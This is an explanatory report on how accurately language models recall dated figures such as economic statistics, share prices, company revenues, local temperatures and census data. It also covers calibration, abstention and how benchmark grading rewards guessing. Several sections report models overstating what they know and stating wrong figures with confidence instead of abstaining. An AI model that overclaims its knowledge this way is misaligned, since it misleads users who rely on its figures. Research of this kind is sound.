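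All seven models were fairly small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters), so this result does not contradict GPT-4o's accurate growth figures. Size made a similar difference in Jia's test of Llama models. The version with 70 billion parameters gave the right direction for 68% of months before its cutoff, while the versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion scored between 43% and 50%, no better than chance.

### Why old forecasts are a poor test

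Good recall makes it hard to test whether a model can forecast. A natural test is to ask for a forecast as of a past date and compare it with what happened. But if the model's training data includes the outcome, the model may recall it instead of forecasting it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by telling models to ignore everything after a certain date.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it about growth from 2011 to 2023. It correctly identified whether growth was above 2.5% in 98.0% of cases. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, without that instruction, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% is based on six quarters at most, but the gap is still too large for forecasting skill to explain.

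The results depended on where the instruction appeared. The 98.0% came from a test in which the restriction was only in the system message, the general instructions that a developer gives a model. When the user's message repeated it, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. Although this looks more like a real forecaster, it does not show that the instruction worked, because a model can give a less accurate answer while the correct figure is still stored in its parameters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can work out from a model's answers alone what the same model would have predicted if it had never seen the outcome.

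In *ExAnte*, Liu and colleagues asked models to pretend it was an earlier date and forecast share prices one year later. They counted a forecast as leaked if its error was less than 3% of the price on the pretended date. For prices that GPT-4o could recall, 87% of its forecasts leaked. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut this to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491, which was more than most of the shares cost at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed closer to the analysts, but 44% of its forecasts still leaked.

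Another check is to give a model the same economic data twice, once with the true date and once with a false one. A forecast that depends only on the data should not change. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, no modern model passes the first test of this kind in Eliseev and Seleznev's *Fake Date Tests* (2026).

When Jia moved the dates by five and a half years, the pessimistic forecasts tended to move with them. Data from a calm period could produce gloomy forecasts if it was labelled as coming from the 2008 financial crisis. The effect was clear in all six models tested from 2026 and in four of five from 2025, but in none of the three open models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Newer models therefore seem more likely to use what they have learned about a period when the prompt gives its date.

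Recall does not necessarily improve a forecast by much. Arunkumar and colleagues used models to read central-bank documents and added the results to a statistical forecast of growth. Using models whose training data could have included the outcomes, instead of ChronoGPT versions whose data could not, changed the forecast error by between −3.4% and +0.9%. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more, so it can't rule out a small advantage. Lin and colleagues' consumer-confidence system had its largest lead over persistence in the months whose index value the underlying model could not recall, which is good evidence that its success did not come from memory.

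### What newer models do

Results for newer models are encouraging on multiple-choice questions. Qian and colleagues removed the numerical questions that could be answered by assuming a value had not changed. On the remaining questions, GPT-5, released in 2025, picked the right value for 76% of the facts, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

Tests without answer options are harder. *MacroLens* (2026) includes a check in which five models had to give a share's closing price on a particular date up to June 2025. Each received 200 combinations of company and date, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the real price:

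| Model | Gave a price | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 0% |
| EXAONE 4.5 | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 8.5% |

When Gemini 3 Flash gave a price, it was within 5% of the actual price only about 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout declined every question, which was probably right for some dates. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, a close relative of GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1's training data may not have included prices from 2025.

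The question format also partly explains the gap between GPT-5's 76% and GPT-5.1's complete refusal. When a model is given four values to choose from, it needs only enough recall to tell them apart. Someone asking a chatbot for an old share price usually doesn't offer options, so the model has to produce every digit.

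## How does recall change for smaller companies, poorer countries and particular places?

The figures that models recall best, such as U.S. unemployment and the level of the S&P 500, are among the most widely reported in the world. Most companies, countries and towns get far less coverage, and models recall their figures much less accurately.

### Company revenues

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested this by asking four models what a company's revenue was in a given financial year. They used 197,011 such questions, covering 17,621 companies on U.S. stock exchanges from 1980 to 2022. They counted an answer within 10% of the real revenue as right and any other number as wrong, and put replies without a number in a third group.

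Llama-3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, gave the correct 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies but the correct 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. Anyone could have looked up the 1995 figures, because the U.S. securities regulator has published companies' annual filings in EDGAR, a free online database, since that year.

The questions for 1995 and 2017 were partly about different companies. To check whether this explained the models' better recall of recent years, Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with 430 companies that had records for all 43 years, and the pattern remained. However, all four models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. The researchers don't explain this drop, but it resembles the weaker recall just before the knowledge cutoff that other researchers found in economic series.

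The effect of company size is large. Shah and colleagues measured size by market value, the price of all a company's shares together, and estimated how the odds of a right answer change with it. If p is the probability of a right answer, the odds are p/(1 − p). For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold larger market value adds 1.0091 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds themselves by:

e^1.0091 ≈ 2.74

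Across the four models, a tenfold increase in company size multiplied the odds of getting revenue right by between 2.5 (GPT-4o) and 3.6 (GPT-4o mini). If the odds rise by a factor of 2.74, a model with a 30% chance of getting one company's revenue right would have about a 54% chance for a company ten times as large, and about 76% for one a hundred times as large. Among the 430 long-lived companies, the effect was somewhat smaller, at 2.0 to 2.6.

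Market value probably matters because people write more about large companies. The models were also right more often about companies with more shareholders on the trading app Robinhood, and about companies whose filings more people looked up in EDGAR.

Some right answers may be guesses that repeat the previous year's revenue, which is still within the 10% tolerance if a company grows by 5% a year. Large companies tend to have steadier revenues, so these guesses would be right more often for them, which could explain part of the size effect. Guessing is less likely to be the main reason, because the results were similar with a tolerance of 5%.

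The same method gave similar results for Spanish football. Shah and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B how many points a team had finished a season with, using 1,676 cases from the top two divisions between 1980 and 2020. The model did better on recent seasons and on teams that finished higher. For teams that finished in the same position, the odds of a right answer were about 23 times higher in the first division than in the second.

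### Why large companies also get more wrong figures

Shah and colleagues report that models are more often right about large companies and recent years, but also hallucinate more about them. The researchers used different measures for accuracy and hallucination.

For years, they use much the same rate as Artificial Analysis, wrong figures as a share of all failures. That rate can rise even when wrong figures are no more common. In this example, the shares of right answers are close to Llama-3-70B's real ones, and the rest are invented:

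| Year | Right | Wrong figure | No figure | Wrong figures as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 6% | 30% | 64% | 32% |
| 2017 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 65% |

The model gives the same number of wrong figures in both years, but the rate doubles in 2017 because it abstains less. A higher rate for recent years therefore shows that a failure is more likely to be a wrong figure, but does not prove that someone asking about a recent year is more likely to get one. Some direct evidence suggests they are, since GPT-4o made more extreme errors in the years when it gave a figure more often.

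For company size, the researchers estimated the chance of a wrong figure among all questions, which makes the result easier to interpret. A market value ten times larger multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by 1.21 for Llama-3-70B and 1.10 for GPT-4o. The multiplier was higher for the two smaller models, at 1.83 for Llama-3-8B and 1.69 for GPT-4o mini.

Combining the two effects for Llama-3-70B shows what this means for someone who asks. The middle row is an invented starting point, and the other rows apply the measured effects to it:

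| Company | Right | Wrong figure | No figure | Right, when the model gives a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth the size | 14% | 26% | 60% | 34% |
| Starting point | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Ten times the size | 54% | 34% | 12% | 61% |

The model rarely declines to answer questions about the largest company, so users are most likely to get a wrong figure when they ask about that company. But when the model does give a figure, it is more likely to be right for the largest company than for smaller ones.

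The models in the full test date from 2024, and newer ones probably score higher. Shah and colleagues also tried GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on a sample of 8,600 questions and found similar trends. GPT-4.5 was right about as often as GPT-4o but gave fewer wrong figures for the most recent years.

### July temperatures around the world

Temperature is useful for comparing recall across places because every place on land has one, whether or not anyone writes about it. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced on a regular grid that left out Antarctica. They asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared the averages with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model.

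GPT-5 did best, with an RMSE of 3.49 °C, and most models fell between 3 and 6 °C. A version of ClimateGPT, a model specialized in climate texts, did worst, at 10.20 °C. The models reproduced the broad pattern of hot deserts, warm tropics and cold high latitudes. A simple rule using latitude and altitude would also capture much of this, so the errors don't show how much the models recalled and how much they estimated.

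Altitude made a big difference. For GPT-5, the results were:

| Altitude | Share of points | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 m | 60.5% | 1.9 °C | 0.1 °C too cold |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.3 °C | 0.6 °C too warm |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.1 °C | 1.5 °C too warm |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.2 °C | 3.8 °C too warm |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.5 °C | 7.3 °C too warm |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.3 °C | 9.5 °C too warm |

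The question gave the coordinates, the country, the region and the nearest city, but no altitude. Mountain towns usually lie in valleys, so a model that recalled the nearest town's temperature would overestimate the temperature on the slopes above it. This may explain some of the error, though the study did not test it.

Without place names (country, region and city), the errors of six model set-ups rose by 22% to 57%, while those of seven others changed by about 1% or less. Kuznetsov and colleagues give an average increase of 27%, but the average across the 13 pairs of errors in their table is about 18%. They suggest that training text links climate to place names more strongly than to coordinates. For example, people writing about July heat in Seville usually name the city rather than give its coordinates.

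The models did much worse on local warming. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked how much the average July temperature at each point had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but they had almost no correlation with the real changes across places. Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller model, gave about 0.8 °C almost everywhere. Someone who asks how much their own town has warmed may therefore get a figure that is about right for the world's land overall, regardless of how much the town has warmed.

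Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that few texts outside the scientific literature discuss temperature trends at a single place. Working out the change from two recalled temperatures would also be hard. If each had an independent error of 2 °C, their difference would typically be off by √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 °C, much more than the warming itself.

### Counties, cities and neighborhoods

Local statistics are difficult even within the United States. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, drew 34 statistics from the Census Bureau and other public sources for 180 U.S. counties, with equal numbers of urban, suburban and rural ones. Half of the resulting questions asked for a number, such as a county's median household income, and an answer had to be within 2% to count as right. Without web search, the scores were:

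| Model | Gave an answer | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-4.1 gave many more wrong figures because it answered every question, while GPT-4o left some unanswered. If that share counts unanswered questions as failures, GPT-4o was right on about 16% of the questions it answered.

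These low scores are partly due to the choice of statistics. Median income is a common figure, but the test also asked for the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilized and the number of one-person mining businesses per 1,000 residents. Some of these figures may appear in only one table, and rates that the researchers calculated may not appear on any web page. The main results also combine all the counties, so they don't show whether models did worse on rural ones. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a follow-up with over 12,000 questions, found serious weaknesses on census figures too.

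Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, asked GPT-4o for 28 statistics about cities, counties and districts and 13 about neighborhoods. They compared its errors with those from guessing that every place matched the average of its group. GPT-4o was more accurate than this guess on 12 of the 28 statistics for larger areas, but less accurate on all 13 neighborhood statistics, which covered taxi trips, crimes and residents' complaints.

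The comparison puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, because the average came from the real data, which the model did not have. Still, if a model's estimates are less accurate than the average, they add more error than information about the differences between places. GPT-4o did best on average home values in 200 U.S. cities, where its error was a tenth of the error from using the average. Property websites publish such values widely, whereas a neighborhood's daily taxi trips usually have to be calculated from raw records.

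### Poorer countries

The first large comparison of countries was *WorldBench*, by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024). It tested 20 models on 11 World Bank statistics, including population and carbon dioxide emissions. The error was the gap between the answer and the real figure, divided by the larger of the two. If a country has 10 million people, answers of 5 million and 20 million both have an error of 0.5.

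In a workshop version of the study, Moayeri and Feizi found that error rates for Sub-Saharan African countries were 1.5 times those for North American ones. Error rates also differed by income level, and the gaps were consistent across models and statistics. Some models cited the World Bank while giving a false statistic. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but later studies have found similar gaps in newer models.

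*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested recall of news events instead of statistics. The questions covered events from 2015 to April 2025 that Wikipedia lists for 22 countries. A model wrote them from the news articles that Wikipedia cites, and nine models answered from memory. For 12 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For events before 2023, which all the models could have learned about, nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points.

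For those earlier events, accuracy was generally higher for countries with larger economies. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with total (not per-person) gross domestic product, 0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and only 0.15 with population. This suggests that the size of a country's economy matters more than its living standards, although 22 countries are too few to settle this.

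*TiEBe* may also understate the gap. It has 3,228 questions about the United States, many of them probably about minor events, and 144 in English about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If Wikipedia lists only the most prominent events for countries with few entries, questions about those countries should be easier.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a particular award in certain years. Across model families and sizes, the models did best on questions about the Americas, followed by Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia.

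However, 78% of the questions are about North America, which leaves fewer for the other continents, and the mix of topics may differ by continent. Most questions cover sports, entertainment, politics and movies. South America's high scores also don't fit a simple link between wealth and recall. *ListQA* is good evidence that geographic gaps persist in 2026, but it offers little evidence of their size for statistics such as inflation or population.

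### What causes the gaps?

Models may recall less about poorer countries and smaller places because people write less about them, much of the text is in other languages, or the underlying data is poor. These causes often occur together. A low-income country may have few news websites, publish reports in a language that is rare online, and hold a census only occasionally.

The company results are the strongest evidence that the amount of text about a subject affects recall. All the companies were on U.S. exchanges, which require regular accounts, and most of the text about them is in English, so differences in language or record-keeping can't explain much of the gap between large and small companies. Smith and colleagues similarly found that recall of scholarly references improves as more works exist on a topic.

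Still, none of the studies of companies or countries counted how often each figure appeared in the training data. They used substitutes such as market value and GDP. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) examined internet use, another possible substitute, across countries. Models estimated survey opinions more accurately where more people were online, but internet use accounted for only 8% to 24% of the variation in error. Estimating opinion is also a different task from recalling a published figure.

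Almeida and colleagues translated their questions to test whether language affected accuracy. In 10 of the 16 non-English-speaking countries, average accuracy changed by less than 3% when they asked in the local language. The gaps between countries were also large when every question was in English, so the language of the question cannot be their main cause. But accuracy fell sharply for questions in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. The questions were otherwise the same, so models were failing in those languages on facts they could recall in English.

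Translating the questions does not test whether the language of the original text affects recall. A fact that appears only in Amharic newspapers may be hard to recall in any language, and *TiEBe* can't separate the effect of the source language from that of a shortage of text.

Poor source data is harder to rule out as a cause of errors in national statistics. The World Bank and a country's own statistical office may publish different figures for the same year, and both may revise them. A model that recalls the national figure could then be marked wrong in a test that uses the World Bank's. *WorldBench* can't distinguish such a mismatch from a failure to recall any figure.

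In *ListQA*, by contrast, every answer came from a Wikipedia table, and an audit found errors in only 1.7% of the questions checked. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the relevant page, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so most failures in that test came from poor recall rather than missing or unreadable information. *ListQA* doesn't report these gains by continent, so they don't directly explain why models scored lowest on questions about Africa and Asia.

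Accuracy also depends on the currency in which a figure is requested. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for the 2021 GDP per person of 148 countries, requesting the same figures in many currencies. Every model did best in U.S. dollars, and the larger models were much less accurate in the currencies of low-income countries than in those of high-income ones.

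This was mostly a conversion problem. For the largest models, reasoning step by step removed almost all of the difference, although answers in Eritrean nakfa could cost up to 300% more to produce than answers in dollars. Someone who wants Ethiopia's GDP per person in birr will probably get a better answer by asking for it in dollars and converting it at an official exchange rate for that year.

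## Can a chatbot tell when it does not know a figure?

A wrong figure does less harm when the chatbot marks it as doubtful. If someone asks for a small company's 2019 revenue and the chatbot replies "$48 million, but I'm not sure of this", they have a reason to check the company's accounts that a plain "$48 million" wouldn't give them. Some people will ignore the warning, and it helps the rest only if warnings appear mostly on wrong figures.

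### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster. Of all the days on which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%, and the same should hold for every other percentage. Here are invented results for a model that gives 100 figures and a confidence for each:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
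|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |

The model is overconfident when it claims to be 90% sure. A common summary, the calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the answers:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points

A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. This model got 65 figures right, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had attached "65% sure" to every answer, but nobody could have told which figures to check. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give a wrong answer every time, with 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. To help readers decide what to check, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

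Models have often been badly overconfident on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, no model had reached 30% accuracy when Kalai and colleagues reviewed the test in 2025. Most had calibration errors above 70%, so they must have been nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong.

### What models claim to know about economic data

Chatbots seldom give a percentage for how confident they are in a figure, so some researchers ask them only whether they know it. Qian and colleagues built a test for this called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 dated U.S. facts from January 1999 to September 2026, including 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the value published at the time.

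The question about headline inflation in June 2023 offers four values: 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In one prompt, the model only picks a value. In a separate prompt, it picks a value and also says whether it knows the answer or is guessing, which makes eight options. It has no web search in either case.

To measure knowledge, the researchers left out the numerical facts that a persistence guess, which picks the option nearest the previous value, gets right. The June 2023 question stays in because the option nearest May's rate of 4.0% was 3.4%, which is wrong. For interest-rate decisions, "unchanged" is right in 78% of months, so the researchers averaged accuracy over the three possible outcomes. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

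| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claimed to know (all facts) | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The rates of claimed knowledge cover all 2,226 facts, but the accuracy figures cover only the controlled ones. This mismatch slightly exaggerates how far GPT-5's claims fell short of its accuracy. The published breakdown implies that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which is still far below its 76% accuracy on them.

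When GPT-5 claimed to know a value, it was almost always right, but its disclaimers were much less informative. For facts up to the third quarter of 2024, where its knowledge ends, it answered correctly for about 75% of the values it said it didn't know. It disclaimed virtually all later facts and got about 33% of them right, not much better than guessing. GPT-5 was therefore much better at recognizing where its training stopped than at recognizing which earlier figures it had retained.

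The gap between how often a chatbot picks the right figure and how often it claims to know it is largest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly picked $55.51.

This may be less of a failure than it looks, because GPT-5 could have said "I know" only for values it was nearly certain of. A person who is 75% sure which of four prices is right might say "I don't know" too. FinDendro didn't record confidence as a percentage, so its results can't show whether GPT-5 applied a strict standard or misjudged what it knew.

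A chatbot that overstates what it can recall can leave the user with a false figure, which is more dangerous than prompting an unnecessary search by understating it. Llama-3.3-70B overstated its recall. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer, Meta, gives December 2023 as the cutoff, so the claims ended closer to the official date than to the point where accuracy fell to about chance. On the economic series, it claimed to know 53% of the values and got 32% right.

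The small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts, although their accuracy was never far above chance. They were right only 7 to 10 percentage points more often when they claimed to know a fact than when they said they did not, so a user could learn very little from the claim.

The seven-quarter gap depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. They treated a model's claims as ending when the share of claimed facts fell below half its level for 2015 to 2020, and they used a similar rule for accuracy. When the thresholds were moved, Llama's gap stayed between six and seven quarters, but GPT-4o's went from one quarter to six.

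Whether a chatbot claims to know a figure can also depend on the wording of the question, even when its accuracy doesn't. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each value, first with no date and then as if it were the end of the previous month. The share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome already fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy. A model's statement that it doesn't know can therefore reflect its instructions rather than what it can recall.

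### Without options to choose from

In FinDendro, a model could say it didn't know a figure and still choose a value, so it gave up little by adding a disclaimer. With an open question, the model has to decide whether to give a figure at all.

GPT-5 looks far less modest when it gets an ordinary question. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, with default settings and no instructions about guessing. The shares below follow from the scores they published:

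| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

GPT-5 answered 93% of the questions and got nearly half of those wrong. The two tests use different facts, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But if a model claims ignorance too often in one format and too rarely in another, its caution varies too much for users to learn to adjust for it.

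The way a question is phrased can also make a model less likely to abstain. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six small open models on 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday, none of which appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen report that even leading models sometimes fail, especially when a question presumes that the invented thing is real.

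"What was this company's revenue in 2019?" also presumes that a figure exists and that the model has it. Asking first whether the model has a reliable figure might help, though nobody in this study tried that with real statistics. Telling the model to answer only if it knows doesn't always work. OpenAI's researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction when they asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and they got three wrong dates.

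### False memories

A model may answer instead of abstaining because it "remembers" something that did not happen. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) looked for such false memories while building Prophet Arena, a forecasting test. They asked models whether they recalled the outcomes of 100 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. All the events were from before the models' cutoffs.

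The models recalled entertainment best. They did badly on weather and politics, where many questions were about one number on one day, such as the highest temperature in Miami on August 29, 2023 or President Biden's approval rating on August 30. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that they recognized events in both categories, but almost everything they recalled about them was false. GPT-5 was more reliable. In economics and politics, it was right every time it answered that it recalled an event, though that may not be many events, since the 100 questions were spread over several categories.

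Some of the wrong answers were partly right. Asked which song was number one on the main U.S. chart on July 13, 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had replaced Morgan Wallen's "Last Night". That change did happen, but on the chart dated July 15, and the model treated the two dates as the same. Someone who asks about inflation could get the same kind of error, because the figure published in July is the rate for June. A model that has retained the figure and its publication date, but not the month it covers, will give a real number for the wrong month, and nothing it has retained would reveal the error.

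Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested whether false memories do more damage than missing ones. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1,300 betting-market questions that had been settled in 2023 and 2024. The prompt told the models not to invent details and to admit when they did not remember an event. The researchers sorted the replies into four groups:

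- the model recalled the wrong outcome
- it recalled nothing
- it recalled the right outcome but gave some false details
- it recalled the right outcome with accurate details

They then had the same models forecast other events. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model had recalled them. Forecast errors were larger where the model had misremembered those past outcomes. Compared with recalling the right outcome with some false details, the estimated increase in the squared error was:

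increase = 0.200 × share recalled wrongly + 0.066 × share not recalled

Misremembering three of the ten past outcomes would raise a model's squared error by about 0.06, compared with about 0.02 if it had not recalled those three at all. Forecasts were no better when the details were right than when some were false.

The study can't prove that false memories caused the bad forecasts, because both could result from a model having seen little text about the subject. The comparison between wrong and missing memories is still useful because it fits a simple explanation. A model that recalls nothing can fall back on general knowledge, such as how often similar events happen, while one with a false memory starts from a wrong premise.

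Models may also be able to partly detect false memories, since they tended to give less extreme probabilities to outcomes they had misremembered than to those they had recalled correctly. A chatbot would be more useful if it warned users when its confidence was lower, instead of stating correct and false memories with the same certainty.

### Checking an answer against itself

A model can sometimes spot false statements by checking its own work. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this by having models write true sentences, change one fact in each to make false ones, and then judge which were which. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned first. It caught more than 80% of those about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. These models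 are old, and their false sentences were deliberate, unlike ordinary recall errors.

Kalai and colleagues tested a check that is closer to normal use. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and if not, it abstained:

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
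| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed up to 13 percentage points of right ones. After the check, a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

### Current scores

In the newest results, models decline to answer much more readily than before. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, it reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that scores zero is wrong as often as it is right.

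Soon afterward only five models were above zero, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy, and the top scores were still far higher:

| Model | Net score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
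| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 |

Most of Google's gain came from fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right and, judging by its net score, about 41% wrong. On the newer, harder set, Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% right and 5% wrong.

The change is even clearer between two closely related models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In results that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026, they got 56% and 55% right, but their net scores (percentage right minus percentage wrong) were 16 and 33, so the share of wrong answers must have fallen from 40% to 22%. The later model recalled no more than the earlier one but gave far fewer wrong answers when its recall failed.

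OpenAI made a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 92% of the time instead of abstaining. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate and did this less often, but still 51% of the time.

That rate is misleading without the share of right answers beside it, because a chatbot that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, so it can't have retained many of the facts and must have declined to answer nearly all the other questions.

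None of these scores is specific to dated figures. A model that abstains well on legal questions may do worse with monthly statistics, where a neighboring month's value can seem as plausible as the right one.

### Why guessing pays

A finished model could abstain on facts it never learned, but models often guess instead. OpenAI's researchers blame the way developers grade them.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, it earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its average score whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

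A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means:

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to its answer that inflation in June 2023 was 3.0%. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining earns zero, then answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, answering earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

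The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Imagine two models that both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets four of them right:

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 0 / 40 | 64 / 36 / 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 64 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 60 | 28 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −44 |

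A company that wants to top a ranking that doesn't penalize wrong answers will prefer the guessing model, even though it gives 36 false answers. OpenAI's researchers examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful-looking answer with factual errors. Developers use test scores to choose training data and model designs as well as to advertise, so the incentive to guess can affect a model throughout its development.

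A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows the effect on real scores. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini the SimpleQA questions as they stood, and then again with an instruction always to make a best guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
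| o4-mini, always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, the older model looks better until both have to guess, when GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead.

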